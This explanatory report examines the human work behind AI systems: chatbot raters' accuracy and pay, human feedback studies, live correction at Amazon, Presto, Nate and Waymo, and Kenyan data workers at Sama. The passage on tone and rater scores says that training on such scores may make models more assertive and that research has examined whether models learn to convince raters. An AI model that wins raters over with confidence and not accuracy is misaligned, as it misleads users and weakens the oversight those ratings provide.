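A Google spokesperson replied that the rule should not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood, such as formatting. That is reasonable if Google keeps ratings of formatting separate from ratings of facts. But if raters must also pick the better answer overall, they may choose one with an error they missed because it is neatly laid out. Raters also could not always limit themselves to formatting. One super rater told Bansal that he recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics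 and mathematics, about which he had "no knowledge".

Jackson-Artis had to write as well as rate. One day she had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert. She imagined someone who had just learned of the diagnosis sitting in a car and "googling what I'm editing". It is not known whether her text contained a mistake or reached the public. But a non-expert would struggle to recognise a wrong treatment that looked right, especially with little time to check.

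Pay started at $16 an hour for generalist raters and $21 for super raters, according to Bansal's interviewees. Outlook Business, citing WIRED, reports that full-time super raters initially earned $28 to $32, and that GlobalLogic later hired people through other contractors at $18 to $22. The two accounts are compatible if the $21 refers to later recruits. In 2023, raters at Appen and Accenture could earn as little as $14. All these rates are higher than data workers in Africa and South America usually receive, but several raters considered them too low for people with advanced degrees. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors lost their jobs in August 2025 amid a dispute over pay and conditions.

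### Google's reply

Google told Bansal that its suppliers employ the raters and temporarily assign them to give outside feedback on its products. It said their ratings are "one of many aggregated data points" that help it measure how well its systems work, and that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

If so, one rushed rating on a medical question will not change what Gemini tells patients. But averaging does not remove mistakes that raters share, and ratings used only to measure a model can still affect which version the company releases. Google's statement does not rule out this indirect effect.

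The statement covers only ratings, but GlobalLogic's workers also edited and rewrote responses, according to HR Grapevine, and Jackson-Artis entered information herself. Google did not explain what happens to the text that raters write. In 2023, it told Alba that a sliding scale gave it "more precise feedback to improve these models", but denied that ratings directly affected the models' output. Both claims can be true if engineers study the results and then decide what to change.

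Google does train some models on human judgements. Jain and colleagues trained a fact-checking model on fact checks written by skilled raters, and a reward model on the same raters' preferences. They also describe training AI raters on human input as current practice. The human raters came from a high-quality pool, and the paper does not connect them with GlobalLogic. Google's statement could therefore be true of GlobalLogic's ratings but not of all the ratings people do for Google.

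### How a confident tone hides errors

Even raters who have time to check may miss errors when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by changing the tone of chatbots' answers. They asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. Hidden instructions told the models to write assertively, like someone who knows the topic well, or cautiously, like someone who does not. Other instructions called for simple or complex language, and some answers had no special instruction.

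Workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, then marked the errors in each answer. All were native English speakers with perfect approval records, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers judged 1,500 answers, and the three researchers checked 300 of these to estimate the true error rates. The results below leave out answers in which the model refused to help.

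| Instruction about tone | Answers marked as factually wrong by workers | Answers marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

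The researchers' percentages are based on only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the true error rates are uncertain. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be explained by chance. The researchers admit that their own judgements were not strictly unbiased. They also used the workers' most common verdict, so an error that only one worker noticed usually did not count.

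Carelessness does not explain the results well. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different prompt, and workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. However, workers also rated these answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its facts. This is a problem for raters who have to judge only the parts of an answer they understand, because a good impression of those parts may affect how they judge the rest.

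Factual errors also had little effect on raters' overall opinion of an answer. Another group of workers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. In the experiment on tone, answers that seemed more assertive tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). Training on such scores may therefore make a model more assertive, and later research has examined whether models learn to convince raters this way.

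Source labels can mislead people, as tone can. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labelling a comment as written by a human or an AI biases people's judgements of faulty reasoning. People also found some faults harder to notice than others, rating hasty generalisations and false choices between two options as more logical than several other fallacies.

### How accurate raters are

Jain and colleagues measured raters' accuracy on a simpler task. They took 1,918 single sentences from answers that Bard had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence true or false, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The researchers then gave the sentences to 475 workers from Prolific, who could search the web.

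On average, the workers were right 75.1% of the time. This figure includes true sentences they correctly accepted, so it is not the share of false sentences they caught. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters of this accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to misjudge the same sentences, as they would if some errors were especially plausible.

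Accuracy rose to 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of workers. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice, but extra time may also have helped. Workers made about 25 ratings an hour in the first round and 13 in the later one, though the two rates are not exactly comparable because the later average includes groups that also had an AI checker's notes to read.

Paying workers extra for correct answers made little difference overall. The researchers offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On 280 especially hard sentences, workers offered the bonus were right 68.9% of the time and the others 67.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus seemed to help on the hard sentences that an AI checker had misjudged, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. This was a short experiment on bonuses, so it doesn't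 show what higher regular pay would do, for example by attracting more knowledgeable people or persuading them to stay.

Studies often treat expert verdicts as the correct answers, so they cannot reveal the experts' own mistakes. Some recent studies have examined those mistakes. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how specialists tested systems that answer questions about research papers. The specialists were exacting about numbers, tables and mathematics, but most did not check citations, which shows that an expert can be strict about factuality and still neglect groundedness.

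An expert and a model may also notice different errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the two on research into microbes that cause cancer. A human evaluator found four errors in how papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of these and three others that the human had missed.

Human labels are least reliable on hard cases. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites an earlier study that re-examined 80 examples where three automated measures had all differed from the human label, and found that the human label was wrong in 35. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed disputed labels for parts of arguments. Of 31 labels where GPT-4o had differed from the human annotators, the annotators were wrong on 13. Both studies looked only at disputed cases, so the share of wrong labels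 in all human work is likely to be much lower.

Raters can also disagree about where an error is. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same set of model-written summaries. One marked 176 and the other 154, but they mostly marked different passages.

Asking raters whether they are experts is not enough. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Online workers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students of English reached 80.8%. The task was not fact-checking, and the study suggests that the workers had misunderstood what counted as expertise. Developers would do better to test candidates on the kind of answer they will check.

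### Whether help makes raters more accurate

Developers can also give raters tools. OpenAI tested a model called CriticGPT that wrote critiques of other models' answers. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors review it. The reviewers came from the pool that had helped to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience programming in Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent about 50 minutes on a typical review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs.

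The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some also lacked knowledge of particular programming tools, and some bugs were hard to find. But CriticGPT raised more false alarms, flagging trivial faults and bugs that did not exist. When contractors edited its critiques, the results were more thorough than critiques contractors wrote alone and had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so an error that CriticGPT missed could easily remain.

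McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed its critique to another contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the first group for suspected problems. Some contractors may also have accepted criticism that merely sounded convincing. The experiment still shows that one rater's approval is weak evidence that an answer has no faults.

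Later tests have compared different kinds of help. Jain and colleagues used a fact-checking model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 hard ones, where its confidence was 62% or less. Different groups of workers then judged these sentences with different parts of its output.

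| What workers saw | Accuracy on all hard sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure in the table is calculated from the published averages. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did well when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than workers with no help, despite a bonus for accuracy and several warnings that the information could be misleading. Showing workers only search results and quotations worked better. This saved them some searching but left the verdict to them. Showing them one argument that the sentence was true and another that it was false did not help, perhaps because there was so much to read.

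Suggested answers can have a similar effect outside fact-checking. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that seeing a model's suggestions shifted crowdworkers' labels towards the model's on a deliberately ambiguous task. The study did not establish whether specialists would be less influenced.

Help that benefits beginners may not benefit experienced raters. By the later round of the DeepMind experiments, unaided workers had become more accurate, and search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing workers the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than workers with no help.

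A company can also divide the work between people and an AI checker. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above a 62% cutoff and used a majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts out of 1,918. When the raters could see search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the second gain may reflect practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the cutoff using the same sentences they tested the method on, so it might be less accurate on new ones.

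This division of work depends on the AI checker being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. If it is confident about a false sentence, no person will see it. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google has cautioned businesses about this kind of automated grading. AI judges can favour long answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and miss incorrect content. Human raters have some of the same weaknesses, so an AI checker may miss the same errors they do. Testing for this requires sentences already known to be true or false, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to collect as models improve.

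## Workers who correct AI systems while customers use them

Workers who do live correction have only seconds or minutes to fix a mistake, because the customer is still using the product. GlobalLogic's raters, by contrast, judged answers that no customer was waiting for.

In a typical system, the software produces an output, such as a list of what a shopper took from the shelves, and a confidence score. Outputs that score above a cutoff go straight to the customer. The software sends the rest to a remote worker, who looks at the video, recording or text and confirms or replaces the output. The company can keep the worker's answer as training data so that the system learns to handle more of these cases alone. Jain and colleagues divided fact-checking between people and a model in much the same way. But a company that promises customers quick answers must also pay people to be on duty when there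 is nothing to check.

### What workers catch and what gets through

Suppose a shop's software handles 10,000 purchases a day and gets 800 of them wrong. The company sets the cutoff so that 1,500 purchases go to workers, at 10 cents a check. These include 600 of the 800 errors, because wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence scores. Workers correct 90% of the errors they see and, to keep the example simple, never spoil a correct purchase. Then

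errors left = errors never sent + errors workers miss = 200 + 60 = 260.

The company can send more purchases to workers by raising the cutoff, but each further correction costs more.

| Purchases sent to workers | Cost per day | Errors never sent | Errors workers miss | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 1,500 | $150 | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| 4,000 | $400 | 100 | 70 | 170 |
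| 10,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The first 1,500 checks remove 540 errors at about 28 cents per error. The next 2,500 remove only 90 more at about $2.80 per error, which is worth paying only if a wrong bill costs the shop more than that. Better workers would not help much at the lower cutoff, because even perfect ones would leave the 200 errors that the software was confident about.

Those 200 errors are also missing from the training data, which consists of cases where the software had low confidence, so training on the corrections may do little to reduce high-confidence mistakes. Some customers will complain, but a shopper who was undercharged has little reason to. The company also has to check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs to find the rest.

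### Amazon's checkout-free shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers leave without paying at a till. Cameras and weight sensors register what each person takes. Amazon emails the receipt afterwards, so there is time for someone to check a doubtful purchase.

In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on its system for cashier-free stores in mid-2022. They labelled images and video to train it and double-checked some purchases. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a later summary, gives the most disputed figure, about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. If that is right, people were doing at least 14 times as many reviews as Amazon wanted.

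The report drew little attention for nearly a year, then spread online, often as the claim that people in India watched shoppers on camera and wrote their bills. The Information's own reporter, Theo Wayt, complained about the distortion in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*. Amazon (2024) denied the story: "Associates don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts." It said that software produces the receipts and that staff label shopping data to improve the models.

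An Amazon spokesperson acknowledged that staff "may also validate a small minority of shopping visits" when the software cannot tell with complete confidence what someone bought, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*. Amazon also called the 70% figure inaccurate, according to *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion*, a Pixel Envy blog post.

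The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggested, since both describe people who label data and check doubtful purchases. Checking purchases is live correction. The dispute is about how often it happened, and part of the gap may come from how each side counted. A customer with a full basket might need several reviews, so 700 reviews could come from 200 out of 1,000 visits. The system may also have improved between mid-2022 and 2024, when Amazon gave its account. But that account gives no figure of its own, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

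The blogger would feel cheated to learn that people had made most of the corrections. Shoppers get a correct bill either way, although some may object to strangers seeing the video. The share of sales that people review matters more to anyone judging whether the technology can pay for itself. By 2024, more than 140 locations run by other companies used the technology.

### Human work sold as automation

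Presto Automation, a California company, sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes how Presto pitched the system to an industry worried about rising wages as a chatbot that could take orders with almost no human help. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking.

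The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, investigated Presto. Its order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), describes how the first version of Presto's own software worked. The software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India. A worker entered the order, and the software read back a confirmation. Because workers entered every order, the software did not use a confidence score to choose which ones to send them. A newer version, on trial from June 2023, needed a worker for about 70% of orders. That figure excludes Presto's largest customer, whose restaurants used another supplier's technology.

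Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, counting only intervention by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that the company was advertising its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". That October, after learning of the investigation, Presto began to explain publicly that off-site workers entered and corrected orders to ensure the desired accuracy. In November it said these workers handled over 70% of orders, and in December it added that this figure applied only to the few sites with the newest version, while workers handled 100% at most others. Gizmodo noticed that Presto had described orders in August as taken "without any human intervention" and later as taken "without any restaurant staff intervention".

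Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. After considering the company's financial condition and cooperation, the SEC imposed no fine but ordered it not to break the rules again.

US prosecutors make a more serious accusation against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate in about 2018. A user tapped once to buy something from an online shop, and AI was supposed to choose the size, fill in the address and pay. The Information, quoted by Gizmodo, explained that this was hard because the software had to find the right buttons on each shop's page without the site blocking it. Fortune (2025) notes that The Information had reported in 2022, about three years before the charges, that Nate used human labour.

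The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the charges against Saniger in April 2025, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. It alleges that he told investors the app was fully automated except for certain "edge cases", when the automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the rate and called the figure a trade secret. Citing the indictment, PhilSTAR Life reports that when a natural disaster in the Philippines left purchases waiting in October 2021, Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania.

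Prosecutors allege that Nate's AI never worked consistently, not that the company had no AI. Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists. Saniger's claims helped him raise more than $40 million. He is presumed innocent unless prosecutors prove the charges.

Using people in this way is not dishonest in itself, and a start-up can reasonably begin with people doing all the work while it builds the software, as Julie Desk did. But investors value automation because when sales double, software costs little more to run, while human order taking costs about twice as much. In the example above, a company that claimed to send 15% of purchases to workers but sent all of them would spend $1,000 a day instead of $150. To describe human backup honestly, a company therefore has to state the share of cases that people handle, including people who work off site.

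### Remote help for driverless cars

Makers of driverless vehicles acknowledge that people help their cars, but they do not disclose how often. Waymo explained in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that a taxi in an ambiguous situation sends a question to a pool of remote agents, such as whether the car is clean or which way to go around an obstacle. An agent with the right training answers, on average within seconds. The car continues to drive itself while it waits and can reject the advice. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

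Waymo's human agents do not steer its cars. A specialist team in the United States has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had used it only in training.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, and about half of its agents worked in the Philippines. The company treats the number of requests as a trade secret, but its staffing limits how much help agents can give. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly trips. That is too little time for them to be secretly driving the cars, though they could be answering several quick questions on every trip.

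Markey's office published its findings on seven companies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to say how often people help their vehicles. Only Waymo used agents abroad, and the report warns that distance may delay their advice. Waymo's median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad, a small difference compared with the seconds an agent takes to answer. The difference would matter more if agents were steering, as Tesla's could do remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

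Every company also said that its software would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard failed in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, according to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and was picking up children. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

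In this case the software had stopped correctly and the person introduced the error, which did not happen in the shop example. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but when it sends a question because its own reading is uncertain, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer. Moving the work back from the Philippines would not have prevented this mistake. Asking a second agent before passing a possible school bus would catch some mistakes of this kind, but it would make the stop longer.

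Remote agents can also help after an accident. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A well-designed system can also cope when nobody answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if a truck got no reply, it would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Presto's first system, by contrast, could not process an order without a worker.

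The fleets still need human help as they grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities in August and that its cars kept meeting situations they were not programmed to handle. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation on 6 November, covering 2,895 of the company's cars. Cars had continued to pass stopped school buses after a software update that Waymo said it had completed a year earlier. The inquiry is mainly about the software, since the regulator is examining whether the update worked, but the Austin case shows that better software would not prevent every such error.

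### Writing as a chatbot

Some workers write a chatbot's whole reply instead of correcting a draft, which makes them imitators in Tubaro and colleagues' scheme. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data worker who spent eight hours a day labelling pornographic video. He then started a second job writing the replies of AI sex chatbots to people he suspected were in the United States.

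Software managed his work and assigned his personas. He might write as a woman to one customer and as a man to the next, which he said took "a lot of creativity and fast thinking". After months of the two jobs he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and he eventually stopped. He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. His testimony is strong evidence that such jobs exist, but it cannot show how many companion chatbots use human workers.

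Secrecy about human workers matters more for a chatbot than for a shop. Someone may confide in a chatbot precisely because they believe that no person will read the messages. If a company admitted that a stranger was writing its chatbot's messages, it would be offering a different service, which many of its customers might not want. Amazon could admit that staff check some purchases without changing what it sells, because a correct receipt is worth the same whether or not a person checked it.

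## Outsourcing firms: contracts, pay and health

Outsiders rarely learn how much of an AI developer's payment to an outsourcing firm reaches the workers. An exception is OpenAI's contract with Sama, a data-labelling company based in San Francisco with most of its workers in Kenya.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama

Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource. She believed that secure digital work at a living wage would help poor people more than aid programmes did. Supporters of this idea called it impact sourcing. According to Vota's *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026), the Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about $1.6 million for its work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) describes how Sama later became a company with investors but still promised living wages and an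 "ethical AI" supply chain.

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. GPT-3 was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text, and OpenAI wanted software to detect it. It sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child abuse, torture or murder in graphic detail. About three dozen workers labelled them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train its detector, which it later built into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

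These workers labelled text rather than judging a chatbot's answers as raters do, but their decisions could be just as difficult. One worker asked OpenAI whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, and the documents contain no reply.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The senior workers who checked their labels could earn up to $2. The workers received between 11% and 16% of the price. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, or 12% to 30% of the price, but it would not say which jobs paid the most. It added that the $12.50 also had to cover offices, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Some gap between price and wages is normal in outsourcing. Without Sama's accounts, nobody can tell how much of the gap was profit.

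The work ended early, and OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Another $1.40 an hour in pay would have roughly doubled most workers' wages and cost about $17,000 before tax. A year later, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors that valued it at $29 billion. It could evidently have afforded better pay, but to ensure that the extra money reached the workers, it would have had to make a minimum wage a condition of the contract.

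Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. That allows about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and almost eight at 70. Some passages were well over 1,000 words, which take most people about four minutes to read. If the workers are right, they could not have read many of the longer passages in full.

OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama limited exposure to explicit content, offered individual counselling and let workers refuse any task without a penalty. The people Perrigo interviewed described different conditions, and OpenAI did not say whether it had ever checked conditions at Sama.

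### How the contract ended

In February 2022 Sama also began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images and charged $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said that it never wanted such images and did not open them.

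Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Four employees told Perrigo that managers had instead blamed bad publicity from his investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, published that same month. Sama's Facebook moderators watched executions, rape and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after the investigation appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The two explanations could both be true, since the images and the bad publicity came within weeks of each other.

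The cancellation protected workers from disturbing text but also reduced their income. Junior labellers had earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the content was explicit. Most of them moved to projects without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. Managers said they did not want to expose staff to such content again. One worker recalled, "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

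### Pay compared with local wages

Google's American raters started at $16 an hour, about twelve times what Sama's junior labellers took home. That gap explains why developers send work abroad, but local minimum wages and living wages are a better measure of how well a Kenyan can live on the money. A living wage is an estimate of what a worker, and usually their family, needs for a basic but decent life.

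Kenya has no universal minimum wage. The rate depends on the job and the place, so whether Sama appears to pay well depends on which minimum is used. Perrigo used the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour at the time, and the junior labellers earned less than that. The gap is uncertain because their pay is given after tax, while minimum wages normally apply before tax. Vota cites a randomised trial of Sama's jobs in which pay of about $301 a month, including benefits, was roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum. That implies a minimum of about $120 a month, whereas the receptionist's minimum comes to about $274 for 180 hours.

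More recent figures come from Fairwork, a research project at Oxford that scores employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. Fairwork (2025) confirmed that Sama's workers in Kenya and Uganda earned more than the legal minimum and received their pay on time. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month. In Uganda it set the lowest salary at $266 in the capital, Kampala, and $247 in Gulu.

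Sama says it bases these salaries on the Anker method, a standard way of estimating a living wage. However, Sama leaves out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants, and food is typically the largest household expense where incomes are low. The salaries are therefore still below independent estimates of a living wage. Some workers told Fairwork that they relied on loans. In shillings, the Kenyan floor is almost 50% higher than the basic salary on the OpenAI project. In dollars, it is about the same as that salary plus the bonus for explicit content.

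Monthly pay can also hide unpaid time. Workers told Fairwork that they might not be paid for meetings, counselling sessions or correcting rejected tasks. A fairer measure is effective hourly pay, the money a worker receives divided by all the hours the job takes. Someone who earns $238 for 180 paid hours makes $1.32 an hour, or $1.19 if the job also takes 20 unpaid hours. When Fairwork raised the problem, Sama changed its overtime policy to count these activities as paid work.

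WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) found a similar pattern in Kenya. WageIndicator, which collects data on wages, worked with Kenya's Data Labelers Association on the survey and received 57 anonymous responses. Most respondents had a degree, and the average age was about 27. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator estimated that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, reached its Living Tariff, the amount a self-employed person needs to cover living expenses and the costs of working. The women also averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

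| Workers | Pay | Compared with a minimum wage | Compared with a living wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior labellers on the OpenAI project, 2021–22 (Perrigo) | $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax | Below the rate for a Nairobi receptionist | No comparison |
| Sama's lowest-paid staff, 2025 (Fairwork) | $238 a month in Kenya, $247 to $266 in Uganda | Above | Below |
| Kenyan data workers, 2026 (WageIndicator) | About $170 a month for women and $200 for men, from their main source of work | Above for 94% of women and 72% of men | Below for all the women and eight in ten men |

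None of these groups is a random sample. The 57 respondents include people who work on task platforms as well as for outsourcing firms, and the survey took place during mass layoffs. The Living Tariff is a demanding standard for an employee whose firm provides the office, electricity and internet connection. But workers can read their pay off a payslip, so their answers about it should be fairly reliable even if the unhappiest were the most likely to respond. Both recent studies found that most pay is above a legal minimum but below what a worker needs to live on.

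### Contracts and working hours

Pidoux and colleagues, who mapped the African industry with union officials, also asked workers about their jobs. The African Content Moderators Union sent out the questionnaire, and 81 people replied. Almost all had been content moderators, who decide which posts to remove from social media, and 83% were out of work at the time. Most of those who named an employer had worked for Sama. Pidoux and colleagues do not claim that the group is representative, and the replies are better evidence about past moderation than about rating chatbots.

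Their answers show that these jobs offered little security. Of the 63 people who described their contracts, 15 had contracts of less than three months and seven had no contract. All but one of the 15 had worked for Sama. Twenty people said their employer had renewed their contract at least three times, which suggests that the firms needed them for longer than their contracts lasted. Among those who gave their hours, 44% had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61% worked more than eight hours.

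Pay was low by national standards too. Of the 56 people who gave a figure, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with average Kenyan earnings of $590. (The paper puts the share earning $500 or less at 72%, but this leaves out five people who earned under $100.)

Fairwork's two assessments show whether outside pressure can improve such jobs. Sama invited Fairwork to inspect its centres in 2023. That April and May, Muldoon and colleagues interviewed workers and managers and watched people work at three sites in Kenya and Uganda. They found low wages, insecure contracts, strict discipline and sexual harassment. Fairwork initially gave Sama zero out of ten. After Sama made 24 changes or commitments, its score rose to five.

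By October 2025 the score had fallen to three. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its commitments, and it no longer gave points for promises that had not produced results. Conditions had not necessarily worsened. Fairwork withholds a point whenever it lacks proof, and it found that some conditions had improved. This time Sama had refused access to its offices and would not approve a survey of all its staff, so the researchers interviewed 32 current and recent workers, whom they found through unions, other contacts and social media.

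One improvement was that contracts now lasted for the whole of a worker's project, rather than being a series of short contracts. But the job was still only as secure as the client's order, and Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years of service.

Muldoon and colleagues blame competition for the slow progress. Much data labelling is easy to move, so a firm that offers longer contracts and higher wages can lose work to a cheaper one in another country. They cite a survey in which companies that buy outsourced work ranked cost and quality above social goals. Vota reports that clients told other researchers a supplier's social impact was "the cherry on top". Sama's record fits this explanation, but one company's record is not enough to separate the effect of competition on pay from that of managers' choices. If competition is the main cause, inspecting suppliers will achieve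 little unless clients also agree to pay more or the law sets a minimum for all of them.

### Disturbing material

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said that labelling text for OpenAI had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of sexual abuse and said of the work, "That was torture." Their accounts show that text alone can cause lasting distress, but four interviews are too few to establish how common such reactions were among the three dozen workers.

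Workers who label images and video for AI systems can also see disturbing things. HapaKenya (2026) summarises an investigation by two Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa into Sama's work on recordings from Meta's smart glasses. The labellers reportedly had to watch pornography and recordings of people using the bathroom and having sex. Some recordings showed bank cards, and others contained conversations about crime and violence. Many of the people recorded probably did not expect a stranger to watch them, which may trouble a worker even when nothing violent happens.

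Less is known about raters. Their exposure to upsetting material depends more on the project than on the job title. Many of their tasks, such as checking the title of a dissertation, contain nothing upsetting. But someone who tests whether a chatbot will describe abuse or help with a crime has to read the answer when it does.

The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that 81% of 144 Sama social-media moderators who had a clinical assessment showed "severe" or "extremely severe" symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. This is strong evidence that the work harmed many people, but it is not a reliable rate for all moderators, because those with symptoms are more likely to seek an assessment. It is even less reliable for text labellers and raters, because the Sama moderators saw graphic violence and sexual abuse for hours each day, much of it in real images and videos.

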